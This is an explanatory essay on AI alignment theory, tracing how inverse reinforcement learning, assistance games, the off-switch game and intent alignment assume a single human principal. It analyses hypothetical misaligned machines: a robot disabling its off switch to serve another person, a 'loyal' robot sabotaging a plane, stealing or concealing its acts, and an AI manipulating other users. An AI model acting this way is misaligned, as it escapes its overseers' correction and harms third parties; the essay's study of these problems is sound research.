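Weighting everyone's utility equally requires a further argument. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* notes that one can simply assume everyone is equal, but that Harsanyi did not think he needed to. In his separate argument, an impartial observer imagines having the same chance of being any member of society and so values the average of everyone's utility. This argument still requires a common scale for Ana's and Ben's utilities, which their choices do not provide.

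Harsanyi believed he had given a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that the economist Amartya Sen later criticized Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. The 1955 theorem gives a machine's designer a reason to use a weighted sum of several people's reward functions as R, but the designer must still decide how much each person counts.

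### Learning the objective from one person's behaviour

In the standard model, someone writes down the objective. Inverse reinforcement learning, which MIRI's research agenda suggested as a way to model an operator, infers it from behaviour instead. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell define the task as finding the reward function that "observed, optimal behavior" maximizes in a Markov decision process.

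The agent the algorithm observes need not be human. Ng and Russell mention learning skilled behaviour from an expert, but also working out what "a natural system" is optimizing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) refer to their introduction for examples such as bees foraging and songbirds singing. A biologist can use the method to explain a bee's behaviour without intending to serve the bee's goals. By 2018, when The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explained the method to a wider audience, the main example was a self-driving car that extracts "that human's reward function" from people's driving data.

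In this method, a reward function fits the observed behaviour if there is no state in which switching to another action would increase the expected future reward. Many functions meet this condition, including one that gives 0 to everything, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breakers that favour reward functions that make the observed action much better than the next best and keep the rewards small.

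Doubling a reward function also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the scale of the learned rewards depends on the tie-breaking rules rather than on the person's behaviour. This does no harm if the machine learns from one person and serves only that person. But if it learns Ana's rewards and then Ben's, it has no evidence about how to compare them. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate each person's rewards, but it cannot determine the weights Harsanyi uses to combine them.

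The assumption that people behave optimally is a weakness even with one person, as Russell later pointed out. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed that every move was rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose. With two people, the assumption can fail in another way. Suppose Ana sets the thermostat to cold on half the nights, Ben sets it to warm on the other half, and the machine sees only the settings. If it takes them for one person's optimal behaviour, it must infer that cold and warm are equally good and that mild is no better than either. Yet mild has the highest sum for the two of them. Researchers do pool people's behaviour in practice, for example by fitting a model of route preferences to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Pooling may be reasonable for drivers who want much the same thing, but it is a poor way to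 settle a disagreement.

### The expert behind the wheel

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng called their demonstrator "the expert". Their stated reason for learning from one was that reward functions are difficult to write by hand. Engineers had told them so, and although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed he could write down a reward function for driving well, which is harder than showing a learner how to drive. The function would have to weigh a safe distance, a reasonable speed, staying away from pedestrians and not changing lanes too often, among other factors.

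"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as which lane the car is in or whether it has just hit something. The algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, by the largest possible margin, and then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats this until the margin is very small. The final policy, or a mixture of the policies found along the way, produces nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so it scores nearly as well under any weights the expert might have, even if the algorithm never finds the expert's true reward function.

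In the driving experiment, one of the two researchers acted as the expert and drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The first priority was to avoid collisions in the "nice" style and to hit as many other cars as possible in the "nasty" style. The algorithm imitated all five styles. It gave collisions a weight of about −0.08 after the nice demonstration and +0.23 after the nasty one, and the nasty learner spent slightly more of its time in collisions than the expert had.

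The other drivers on the simulated road have no reward functions, and the machine gives their safety only as much weight as the expert does. This is a pure form of the single-principal assumption, although Abbeel and Ng chose the nasty driving style to test imitation and did not recommend serving such a driver. In a footnote, they suggest that the true reward function in driving is perhaps one's "personal happiness".

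Abbeel and Ng propose a second role, that of "the agent designer", who tests the policies the algorithm produces and picks an acceptable one. A designer who was not also the expert could reject every policy learned from a nasty driver. In the experiment the researchers filled both roles themselves, so nobody had to decide whose judgment should prevail.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

An apprentice learns to do an expert's job, whereas an assistant helps someone who is still doing the job. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call the person who needs help "the agent", while other writers call that person the principal. They had published a first version of the model in 2007, intended for uses such as organizing tasks for knowledge workers and helping people with dementia.

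At the start of each episode, the agent picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees everything the agent does but not the goal. The two then take turns acting, and the assistant uses each of the agent's actions as evidence about the goal. If the agent fetches rice, for example, it is probably not making pasta. The assistant tries to maximize the expected total reward. Because the two share an objective, Fern and colleagues write, "all rewards are viewed from the perspective of the agent".

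Fern and colleagues wrote that one assistant would serve "a variety of initially unknown agents", but in their model it serves them one at a time. They also hoped to use such assistants in "smart homes" that open doors and switch on appliances. Two people in such a home could easily want different things at once, and the model cannot represent the second person's goal. Fern and colleagues discuss how to relax several of their simplifying assumptions, including that the person and the assistant take turns and that the assistant sees the whole state of the world, but they do not list the restriction to one person among them.

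*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still studies one human and one robot who take turns, and only the human knows the goal at first. The robot's inferences depend on the human's whole strategy, and the two choose their strategies as a team. In the 2014 model, by contrast, the agent acts only on its goal and the current state of the world, and does not try to teach the assistant anything.

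## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: one human and one robot

An assistant that learns what Ana wants by watching her still needs a reason to use that knowledge for her benefit. In 2016, four Berkeley researchers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, proposed a game that gives the assistant such a reason. Abbeel and Russell had both helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, and "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" begins by identifying two faults in that method.

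One fault of inverse reinforcement learning is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning, and adopts her reward function as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching. Someone who wants to teach a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, even though that is a slower way to make a cup. A robot that treats every action as an efficient attempt to get coffee will misinterpret the lesson.

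### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the human a player with a strategy of her own. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, which most researchers now call an assistance game, has two players, the human **H** and the robot **R**. Its full description is the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where S, T and γ are the states, the probabilities of each next state and the discount factor, as in a Markov decision process, except that the next state now depends on both players' actions. The other parts are:

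- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R is a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and the parameter θ.
- P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.

The parameter θ represents whatever the robot would need to know about the human's preferences. At the start, a state and a θ are drawn from P₀. Only the human observes θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both see the current state and choose an action. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on past rewards, which could reveal θ.

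If the human does better when the robot understands her, she has a reason to teach it, and the robot has a reason to learn because it receives the same payoff. The game contains no separate instruction to teach or to learn.

### Paperclips and staples

The paper's example has two rounds. In the first, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. In the second, the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

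Suppose the human ignores the robot. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the human has stopped acting, the robot should behave as if θ equalled its average. It therefore makes 90 paperclips, which it expects to be worth 67.5, rather than 50 of each, which are worth 50 whatever θ is. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

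A human who knows how the robot will respond can do better. If she makes two paperclips, she gets 2θ from her own work and 90θ from the robot's, or 92θ in total. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, she gets 1 from her own work and 50 from the robot's, or 51 in total, whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Two staples give her 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446.

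When θ = 0.52, a human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, and the total value is 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one paperclip and one staple instead, the total is 51. She loses 0.04 on her own two items, but the robot's output is worth 3.2 more to her.

The robot also has to understand her new strategy. When it sees one of each, it now infers that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The average is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. When it sees two paperclips, it infers an even higher θ than before, so it still makes 90 paperclips. Neither player can gain by changing, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Russell (2019) works through the same example in *Human Compatible* and describes the human's choices as a simple code that emerges from the game. He adds that the robot acts just as it would if it knew her preferences exactly. This is very nearly right, but a robot that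 knew θ would switch to 90 paperclips at 5/9, or 0.556, instead of 0.554.

In this example, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27, averaged over all values of θ. The example proves that behaving like an expert is not always the best way to teach, but it reveals little about how much that matters. A simulation in the same paper gives better evidence. A robot watched a demonstration on a grid where some areas were more rewarding than others, then had to collect rewards by itself from a random starting point. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited other good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better on all three measures after the teaching demonstrations. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the result shows what a good teacher could achieve but is not evidence of how people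 teach.

### What one human makes possible

Because the human and the robot share a payoff, whatever is better for one is better for the other, and the best pair of policies is the pair with the highest expected total reward. The human has no reason to mislead the robot, since a misled robot would work towards the wrong thing and lower her payoff. But several pairs of policies may be equally good, and the players may then aim at different ones, like two people in a corridor who both step to the same side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to future work, and admitted that programming both players to follow one agreed plan is "clearly infeasible in reality".

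Having one human also simplifies the calculation. When players share a reward but see different things, finding their best joint plan is usually extremely hard, because the plan must allow for everything one player might have seen and the other might not. In a CIRL game, both players see every state and action, and the only private information is θ, which never changes. Theorem 1 of the paper uses this to reduce any CIRL game to a single-actor decision problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, in which some policy earns as much reward as any pair of policies in the original game.

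The single actor is an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make one of each if θ is near 0.5, and otherwise make two of whichever you prefer". The human applies the rule to her own θ. The coordinator sees what she does and updates the probability of each θ. Those probabilities and the current state contain everything about the past that matters for the future, so the robot can base its actions on them alone.

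With ten world states and five possible values of θ, the coordinator faces 50 hidden states. The problem can still be difficult because the coordinator has many rules to choose from. If the human has three actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules for her at every step.

Suppose the robot serves Ana and Ben, who have different reward functions. The definition fails because it gives the robot "the human's reward" and there are now two, so somebody has to choose how to combine them. If the robot maximizes the sum, its payoff is no longer the same as Ana's, which is still only her own reward. One can still calculate the policies that would produce the highest sum if everyone followed them, but Ana may get more reward by departing from hers.

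In the heating example, Ana values cold, mild and warm at 10, 6 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 7 and 9, so mild has the highest total, and Ana gets 6. If she behaves like someone who values mild at only 1, and the assistant believes her, the totals become 10, 8 and 9. The assistant then chooses cold, so Ana gets 10 and Ben gets nothing. In the paperclip game, a human at 0.52 makes one of each so that the robot will serve her better, and the robot can safely rely on her choice. With two people, the assistant can no longer treat everything Ana does as a lesson, because she can use its trust to gain at Ben's expense.

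The reduction to a single actor would still work with a second person who wanted the same thing. If Ana and Ben both wanted the highest sum, the coordinator could give each of them a rule, and the number of hidden states would be |S| × |Θ| × |Θ|, or 250 in the example above. The reduction fails when they want different things, because each may have a reason to ignore the coordinator's rule. The mathematics therefore depends more on the absence of conflict than on having only one person, and using a single human is the simplest way to guarantee that absence.

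### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had studied at MIRI. In the game, the robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

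Suppose the action is worth either +40 or −60 to her, with equal chance, and only she knows which.

- If the robot acts at once, the average result is (40 − 60)/2 = −10.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it waits, a rational human allows the action when it is worth 40 and stops it when it is worth −60. The average is (40 + 0)/2 = 20.

A robot that aims to do what is best for its owner should wait for her approval before acting, even if it expects the action to be good. Russell describes a robot that could book a hotel worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, but waiting is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that she will approve, and the average value is 30 when she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly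 better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The argument requires the human's decision to depend on what the action is worth to her. If lightning pressed the switch half the time at random, waiting would average −5 in the first example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Human mistakes also make waiting less valuable. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 20 − 50p, which beats switching off only when p is below 40%. If the stakes are reversed, so that the action is worth +60 or −40, the robot should act without asking once p exceeds 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

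Although an overconfident robot is hard to correct, one that is less confident than it should be does little useful work.

Later researchers found further conditions for the robot's deference, still with only one human. Russell notes that a robot may have ruled out the true value from the start. If it is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to its owner, and the true value is 12 cents, it will gradually become sure that the value is 25 cents and stop deferring to her. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning at all, and that one that does might not be certain to learn our actual preferences.

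The human may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The human knows which of two versions of an operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, and new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, she approves only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So under the best plan for the pair, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

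### Two people and one switch

The off-switch result assumes that the person at the switch is also the person whose welfare the robot maximizes. With two people, one can control the switch while the robot maximizes the other's welfare.

Suppose Ana holds the robot's off switch, and the robot maximizes the sum of her reward and Ben's. An action would be worth −40 to Ana and +60 to Ben, and the robot knows both numbers. If it waits, Ana switches it off and the sum is 0. If it disables the switch and acts, the sum is 20. A robot that served only Ana would let her stop it, but this one has a reason to disable the switch, even though Ana is perfectly rational and it gives her interests the same weight as Ben's.

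Uncertainty again gives the robot a reason to wait, but it doesn't determine who should have the switch. Suppose the action is equally likely to be good or bad for each person, independently of the other, and each wants to stop it only when it is bad for them personally. The table shows the average sum for four rules, with the two sets of stakes used above.

| Who can stop the robot | +40 or −60 for each person | +60 or −40 for each person |
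|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the robot acts | −20 | 20 |
| Ana alone | 15 | 35 |
| Either of them | 20 | 30 |
| Only both together | 10 | 40 |

Giving each of them a veto is best when the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit, and requiring both to agree before the robot stops is best when the benefit is larger. Unlike in the one-human game, someone has to choose what "defer to the humans" means, since it could describe any of the last three rows. That choice already requires a common scale and a decision to add up the two rewards. Ben might also object to a rule that is best on average but lets the robot do something worth −40 to him whenever Ana approves.

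### What the 2016 papers said about other people

The formal definition in the CIRL paper has one human, but the abstract opens with several. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write there that a helpful system must align its values with those of "the humans in its environment" and maximize value for them. They do not explain the change from several humans to one.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" returns to groups of humans in one sentence of its related-work section. After describing research that infers several people's payoffs from how they behave towards each other, the paper suggests that it "would be interesting" to extend CIRL to a robot that maximizes the collective utility of a group of humans who may have competing objectives. It compares this extension to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interests still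 produce a good collective result. The comparison suggests that its authors already saw that people in such a group might act strategically. The paper's conclusion, however, names the coordination problem between one human and one robot as an important direction for future work and does not mention groups.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more explicit in the off-switch paper, where they call the game an abstraction, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, that stands in for situations that may have many humans and many machines. At the extreme, they write, **H** and **R** could represent the human race and all AI systems. They expect their main lesson, that machines should be uncertain about the value of their actions, to carry over to more complex cases, and they list "adding a second human" among the complications for future work to examine.

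That paper later adds a second person, a designer who programs the robot for a customer the designer has never met. The designer knows how preferences vary among customers, perhaps from market research, and the robot uses this as its starting belief about its own customer's preferences. But each robot still serves one customer, and the designer only wants it to work well.

Both papers thus acknowledge that assuming one human is a simplification. The broader claim, that the game can represent humanity as a whole, is weaker than it looks. The off-switch theorem requires **H** to stop the robot exactly when stopping is better for **H**. Humanity has no single decision-maker to operate the switch, and a group may not even have a consistent view of what is better, as the household vote on dinner showed.

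### Russell on loyal machines

Russell took up the subject at length three years later in *Human Compatible*, where he calls the human Harriet and the robot Robbie. He begins chapter 9 by saying that a world with one perfectly rational Harriet and one helpful Robbie would be in good shape. He considers using the two as a model for humanity and its machines, but objects that the human race "is not a single, rational entity". He writes that work on the difficulties this creates "has barely started".

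Russell thinks differences in taste are the easiest of these difficulties to handle. A robot in his scheme predicts people's preferences without adopting them. It can avoid cooking meat for a vegetarian household and cook it for the neighbours who borrow the robot at the weekend. In principle, machines could learn eight billion sets of preferences, and they would rarely have to start from nothing because people have so much in common.

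Trade-offs between people are harder, and they arise even when everyone has identical preferences. If everyone wants to rule the universe, nearly everyone will be disappointed. Russell first considers ignoring the problem by building "loyal" machines, which attend only to their owner's preferences. This proposal would apply the single-principal assumption to real products, and he argues against it.

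In Russell's example, Harriet has forgotten her wedding anniversary dinner, which clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general. Robbie solves the problem by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. A Robbie that serves Harriet's preferences will never do such a thing if she cares about other people, but if she doesn't, it might also steal from online bank accounts for her. Russell argues that making owners legally liable for what their robots do would not help, because a loyal robot would make sure nobody could detect what it did.

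A robot loyal only to its owner could be intolerable even if it obeyed the law. It would push into queues whenever it could, and if a passer-by had a heart attack while it was bringing the shopping home, it would walk on so that its owner's ice cream did not melt. Russell thinks that people mostly don't exploit legal loopholes because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they are not clever enough to find the loopholes. Neither reason would restrain a clever and purely loyal machine. The robot would be worse still if its owner enjoyed other people's suffering, because it would look for ways to make them suffer.

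The economist Robin Hanson objected to this argument in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that if most people had advanced robots, those robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, so smart robot servants need not cause more trouble than smart human ones. This is a reasonable answer to theft and queue-jumping among people with equally good robots. It offers less protection to people with worse robots or none, and it gives no robot a reason to stop and help a stranger having a heart attack. Russell's loyal robot acts only on Harriet's preferences, without the conscience a human servant would usually have.

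### The robot that leaves for Somalia

Russell's main alternative to loyalty, a machine that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences, also has problems. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot Robbie for dinner. Robbie answers that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Russell points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and it would help no one. He concludes that Robbie must have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, or that society should compensate her when it wants Robbie to help others.

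Hanson replied that any extra weight on Harriet's interests could again lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. He is right that this could happen. A robot that counts her interests twice as heavily as a stranger's will take something worth 6 to her even if the stranger loses 10. But it will not take it if the stranger loses 13, whereas a purely loyal robot would take it however much the stranger lost. Russell's compromise limits the harm but leaves open what the weight should be.

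Russell is more hopeful than many economists that a machine can compare Ana's rewards with Ben's. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors. A machine might start with a broad guess and improve it, for instance by comparing what each person would trade for five minutes of waiting time, or by using findings from neuroscience. This would help with the problem that the heating example left unsolved, but it rests on his intuition that such comparisons are meaningful.

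People also care about one another, and simply adding up their preferences can then produce odd results. Russell writes each person's utility as their own well-being plus a caring factor times the other person's well-being. For Ana and Ben,

U(Ana) = w(Ana) + C(Ana) × w(Ben)

U(Ben) = w(Ben) + C(Ben) × w(Ana).

If Ben's caring factor is 0.5 and Ana's is 0, the sum of their utilities is 1.5 × w(Ana) + w(Ben). A robot that maximizes the sum will favour Ana because Ben is kind and she is selfish. Russell accepts that this may look grossly unfair, but argues that Ben, as the model describes him, is content with the outcome and would resist a transfer from Ana to himself. If Ben would resent the outcome, Russell says, the model needs another term for resentment. He finds negative caring factors, which describe people who gain from another's misery, really problematic. He cites John Harsanyi's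 proposal to ignore such preferences, so here too somebody has to decide which preferences enter the sum.

Russell helped to write the one-human game but also argued at length against building machines that serve one human, so he cannot have meant the game to describe whom machines should serve. In his notes, he treats it as a starting point and describes an early extension, in which the human, Harriet, does not yet know her own preferences, as the next step "for the one human–one robot case". The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), his research centre at Berkeley, takes the same position in a progress report. CHAI (2022) credits "the simple, single-human/single-robot assistance game" with many insights and treats it as a model of humanity and its machines, "each construed monolithically", before turning to the complications that more people bring.

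### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have since built assistance games with several humans, but the main line of work on solving the games still uses one human. For years the games were hard to solve at scale, and earlier studies used simple grid worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals for the robot to choose between.

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, tested a much larger game based on the block-building video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant work on a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

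AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by using a neural network to help it search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts what the human will do and which actions will earn rewards, so the search can account for the assistant's uncertainty about the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues first tested it with a simulated human on 1,000 houses it had not seen in training.

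| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| With standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With the best modified version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions to build their houses with the assistant than without it, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. The assistant learned from corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

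This result removes much of the doubt that assistance games of a realistic size can be solved. It doesn't bear on disagreement between people, because each game has one plan and one person who knows it. If two players wanted different houses on the same plot, a broken block might mean that the wall was too high or only that the block was part of the other player's house. Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will replace the usual way of training chatbots, which relies on human ratings. A chatbot often receives instructions from an operator as well as a user, so the restriction to one human would matter more there than in Minecraft.

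Two papers from July 2026 also assume a single human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game many times and must learn to understand each other. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but each round has only one set of preferences, and both players receive the same reward.

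The other paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looks at how a robot's interpretation of a human's behaviour affects her control over it. The human wants one of two shapes made of blocks. For the first shape, the next block has to go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top. The robot thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants the first. If she puts a block at the side, a robot that assumes she is working alone raises this only to 46%, because half the people who want the second shape would have done the same. It then builds the second shape, and nothing she could have done would have stopped it. A robot that assumes she is teaching it infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so it builds the first. The paper counts this as a gain in corrigibility, since she can now get either shape whatever the robot believed at the start.

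## Intent alignment: doing what the operator wants

An assistance game gives the robot a payoff that depends on a human's hidden preferences. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined alignment without such a model in a short post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018). An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On this definition, researchers would solve alignment by working out how to build powerful AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Christiano and others later called this property intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment".

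### Motive and competence

Christiano compared A to a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what H wants. The assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or know too little about H's tastes. They might even build an AI that turns out not to be aligned. None of this makes the assistant less aligned in Christiano's sense, and knowing more about H wouldn't make them more aligned, because he used the word to describe their motives, not their knowledge or ability.

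In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to the specific thing H wants, which is oranges, so the claim is false. On the *de dicto* reading, A's aim is to do whatever H wants, so the claim is true even though A is wrong about what that is. Christiano meant the *de dicto* reading, so he counted the trip for apples as aligned behaviour.

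If A is told that H wants oranges, it will change its shopping list if its aim is "what H wants", but not if its aim was simply to buy apples. The definition also excludes some assistants that buy the right things. If A buys oranges only to win H's trust before emptying her bank account, it has done what she wanted today but is not aligned with her.

An aligned AI would also try to follow H's wishes about when to ask her questions. It should weigh how much the choice matters to her, how sure it is of what she wants, and how annoying the interruption would be. It can get this wrong too, and fail to ask when it should have.

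Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". He did not know how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. He argued that an AI's motive can't be inferred just from what its training optimized, since natural selection optimized humans for reproduction and people are not all trying to reproduce as much as they can. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying", and he made clarifying it part of the alignment problem. But he left the question of which thing is right out of that problem. An aligned AI would try to work that out and, like a person, might fail.

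### Hugh and Arthur

The post gives no reason for having only one H. Christiano had been writing about a single human for years. His 2014 post "Approval-directed agents" calls the human Hugh and the AI Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano proposed this as an alternative to giving a machine a goal. Hugh only has to judge actions, not write down everything he values, as the designer of a reward function must. A machine with a slightly wrong goal also has a reason to resist correction, which was the trouble with MIRI's shutdown button. Arthur has no such reason as long as it expects Hugh to give a low rating to any action that would stop him from correcting it.

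The scheme needs one rating for each action. If Arthur worked for Ana and Ben, it would have two ratings for cold and two for warm, and somebody would have to tell it how to combine them. A committee with an agreed scoring method could take Hugh's place, so the scheme does not strictly require one person. Christiano was more concerned that Hugh may not understand the actions of a machine much cleverer than he is, and suggested that Hugh could use Arthur's help to evaluate them. Understanding the machine's actions is just as serious a problem with one overseer as with a thousand, which may explain why one seemed enough, though Christiano did not say so.

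### How the word narrowed

"Alignment" had meant something broader, even to Christiano. In a postscript, he explains that he used to call his problem "the AI control problem", following Bostrom. He had used "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of building AI systems that share human preferences or values, which includes working out what those are.

When Christiano republished the post in November 2018, a long argument about the word "alignment" followed in the comments. He recalled that he had switched to the term in 2017, after an email discussion with several people from MIRI. One of them, Rob Bensinger, disliked the word "control" and suggested "AI alignment" as a name for what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem, between a project and its machine. Christiano thought in hindsight that he had misunderstood Bensinger's intention, but he still saw his definition as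 a natural reading of the suggestion, because an agent that is trying to do what its principal wants seems to have solved the principal-agent problem. His definition mainly left out confinement, such as locking an AI in a secure box. Confinement limits the damage from an AI that wants something different from its operator, whereas alignment removes the difference. Bostrom's second problem already treated the project as a single party, so a name suggested for that problem was likely to carry the assumption of a single principal.

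Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long taken part in these discussions, thought MIRI had used "alignment" in a broader sense first and that this sense should have priority. He pointed to Arbital, a website where MIRI researchers explained their ideas. It defined AI alignment as the whole research topic of developing advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes. MIRI had also replaced the term "Friendliness", which covered the problem of working out what people value, with "alignment", which seemed to him an exact synonym.

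Christiano replied that MIRI's first definition, a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", was basically the same as his, and that practically all of MIRI's research fitted the narrower meaning. He was probably right about the research, but the two definitions differ more than he acknowledged. Soares and Fallenstein had not said whom the goals should benefit, and in their footnotes they considered possible beneficiaries ranging from the operators to all sentient beings. Christiano's definition has one beneficiary, H, and a system that meets it is only as beneficial as H's wishes.

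Dai's more serious objection was that the definition moved two problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence": helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. An AI that sincerely tries to help might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgment cannot keep up, or persuade them with arguments that are compelling but wrong. Such an AI would still be aligned under Christiano's definition. Dai worried that readers would conclude that these dangers were minor, or would mistake Christiano's optimism about alignment for optimism about the whole problem of making AI go well.

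Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, liked the division between motive and competence because it isolated the main danger. He argued that an AI that tries to do what we want may make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. He too would have liked to use the division without implying that only motive is urgent, but he suspected it was too late to remove that implication.

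Christiano conceded part of the objection. He had written in the post that he liked broader definitions less because they include many problems he thought much less urgent. He now said that he shouldn't have written this, and that it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities by implication. He also granted that choosing a meaning for a word with so much history is "a bit loaded". But he still wanted to discuss, work on and compare the problems separately, because they seemed to him different in kind and people disagree about how much each one matters.

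This is a reasonable position, and part of the remaining disagreement was about the word "wants". Dai described an H who misunderstands her own deepest values and asks for something harmful. He thought an AI that does as she asks would be aligned on Christiano's definition but not on MIRI's. Christiano answered that by "want" he meant a hard-to-define idealization, not whatever H asks for. Dai pointed out that few readers would guess this from the ordinary meaning of the word. Yudkowsky had idealized Fred's wishes in a similar way in his example of the diamond. He had gone on to ask what happens when billions of people's idealized wishes conflict, whereas Christiano's definition covers only one person.

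The number of people hardly came up in the exchange. Dai came closest to raising it when he mentioned manipulation by "AIs aligned to other users". If Ana and Ben each have their own assistant, Ana's might try to talk Ben out of wanting the house warm. Both assistants would be aligned, since each would be trying to do what its own H wants, but their alignment would not protect Ben from this manipulation.

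### "A single agent to a single user"

Later in 2018, a team mostly from DeepMind published a research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), that used a different word, "user", for the person in charge. The team asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions" and called this the agent alignment problem.

Leike and colleagues define alignment by behaviour, so their definition is stricter than Christiano's in one respect. An assistant that brings apples to someone who wanted oranges has not behaved in accordance with the user's intentions, however hard it tried. Leike and colleagues count knowledge of the user as part of the solution. Their two main assumptions are that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

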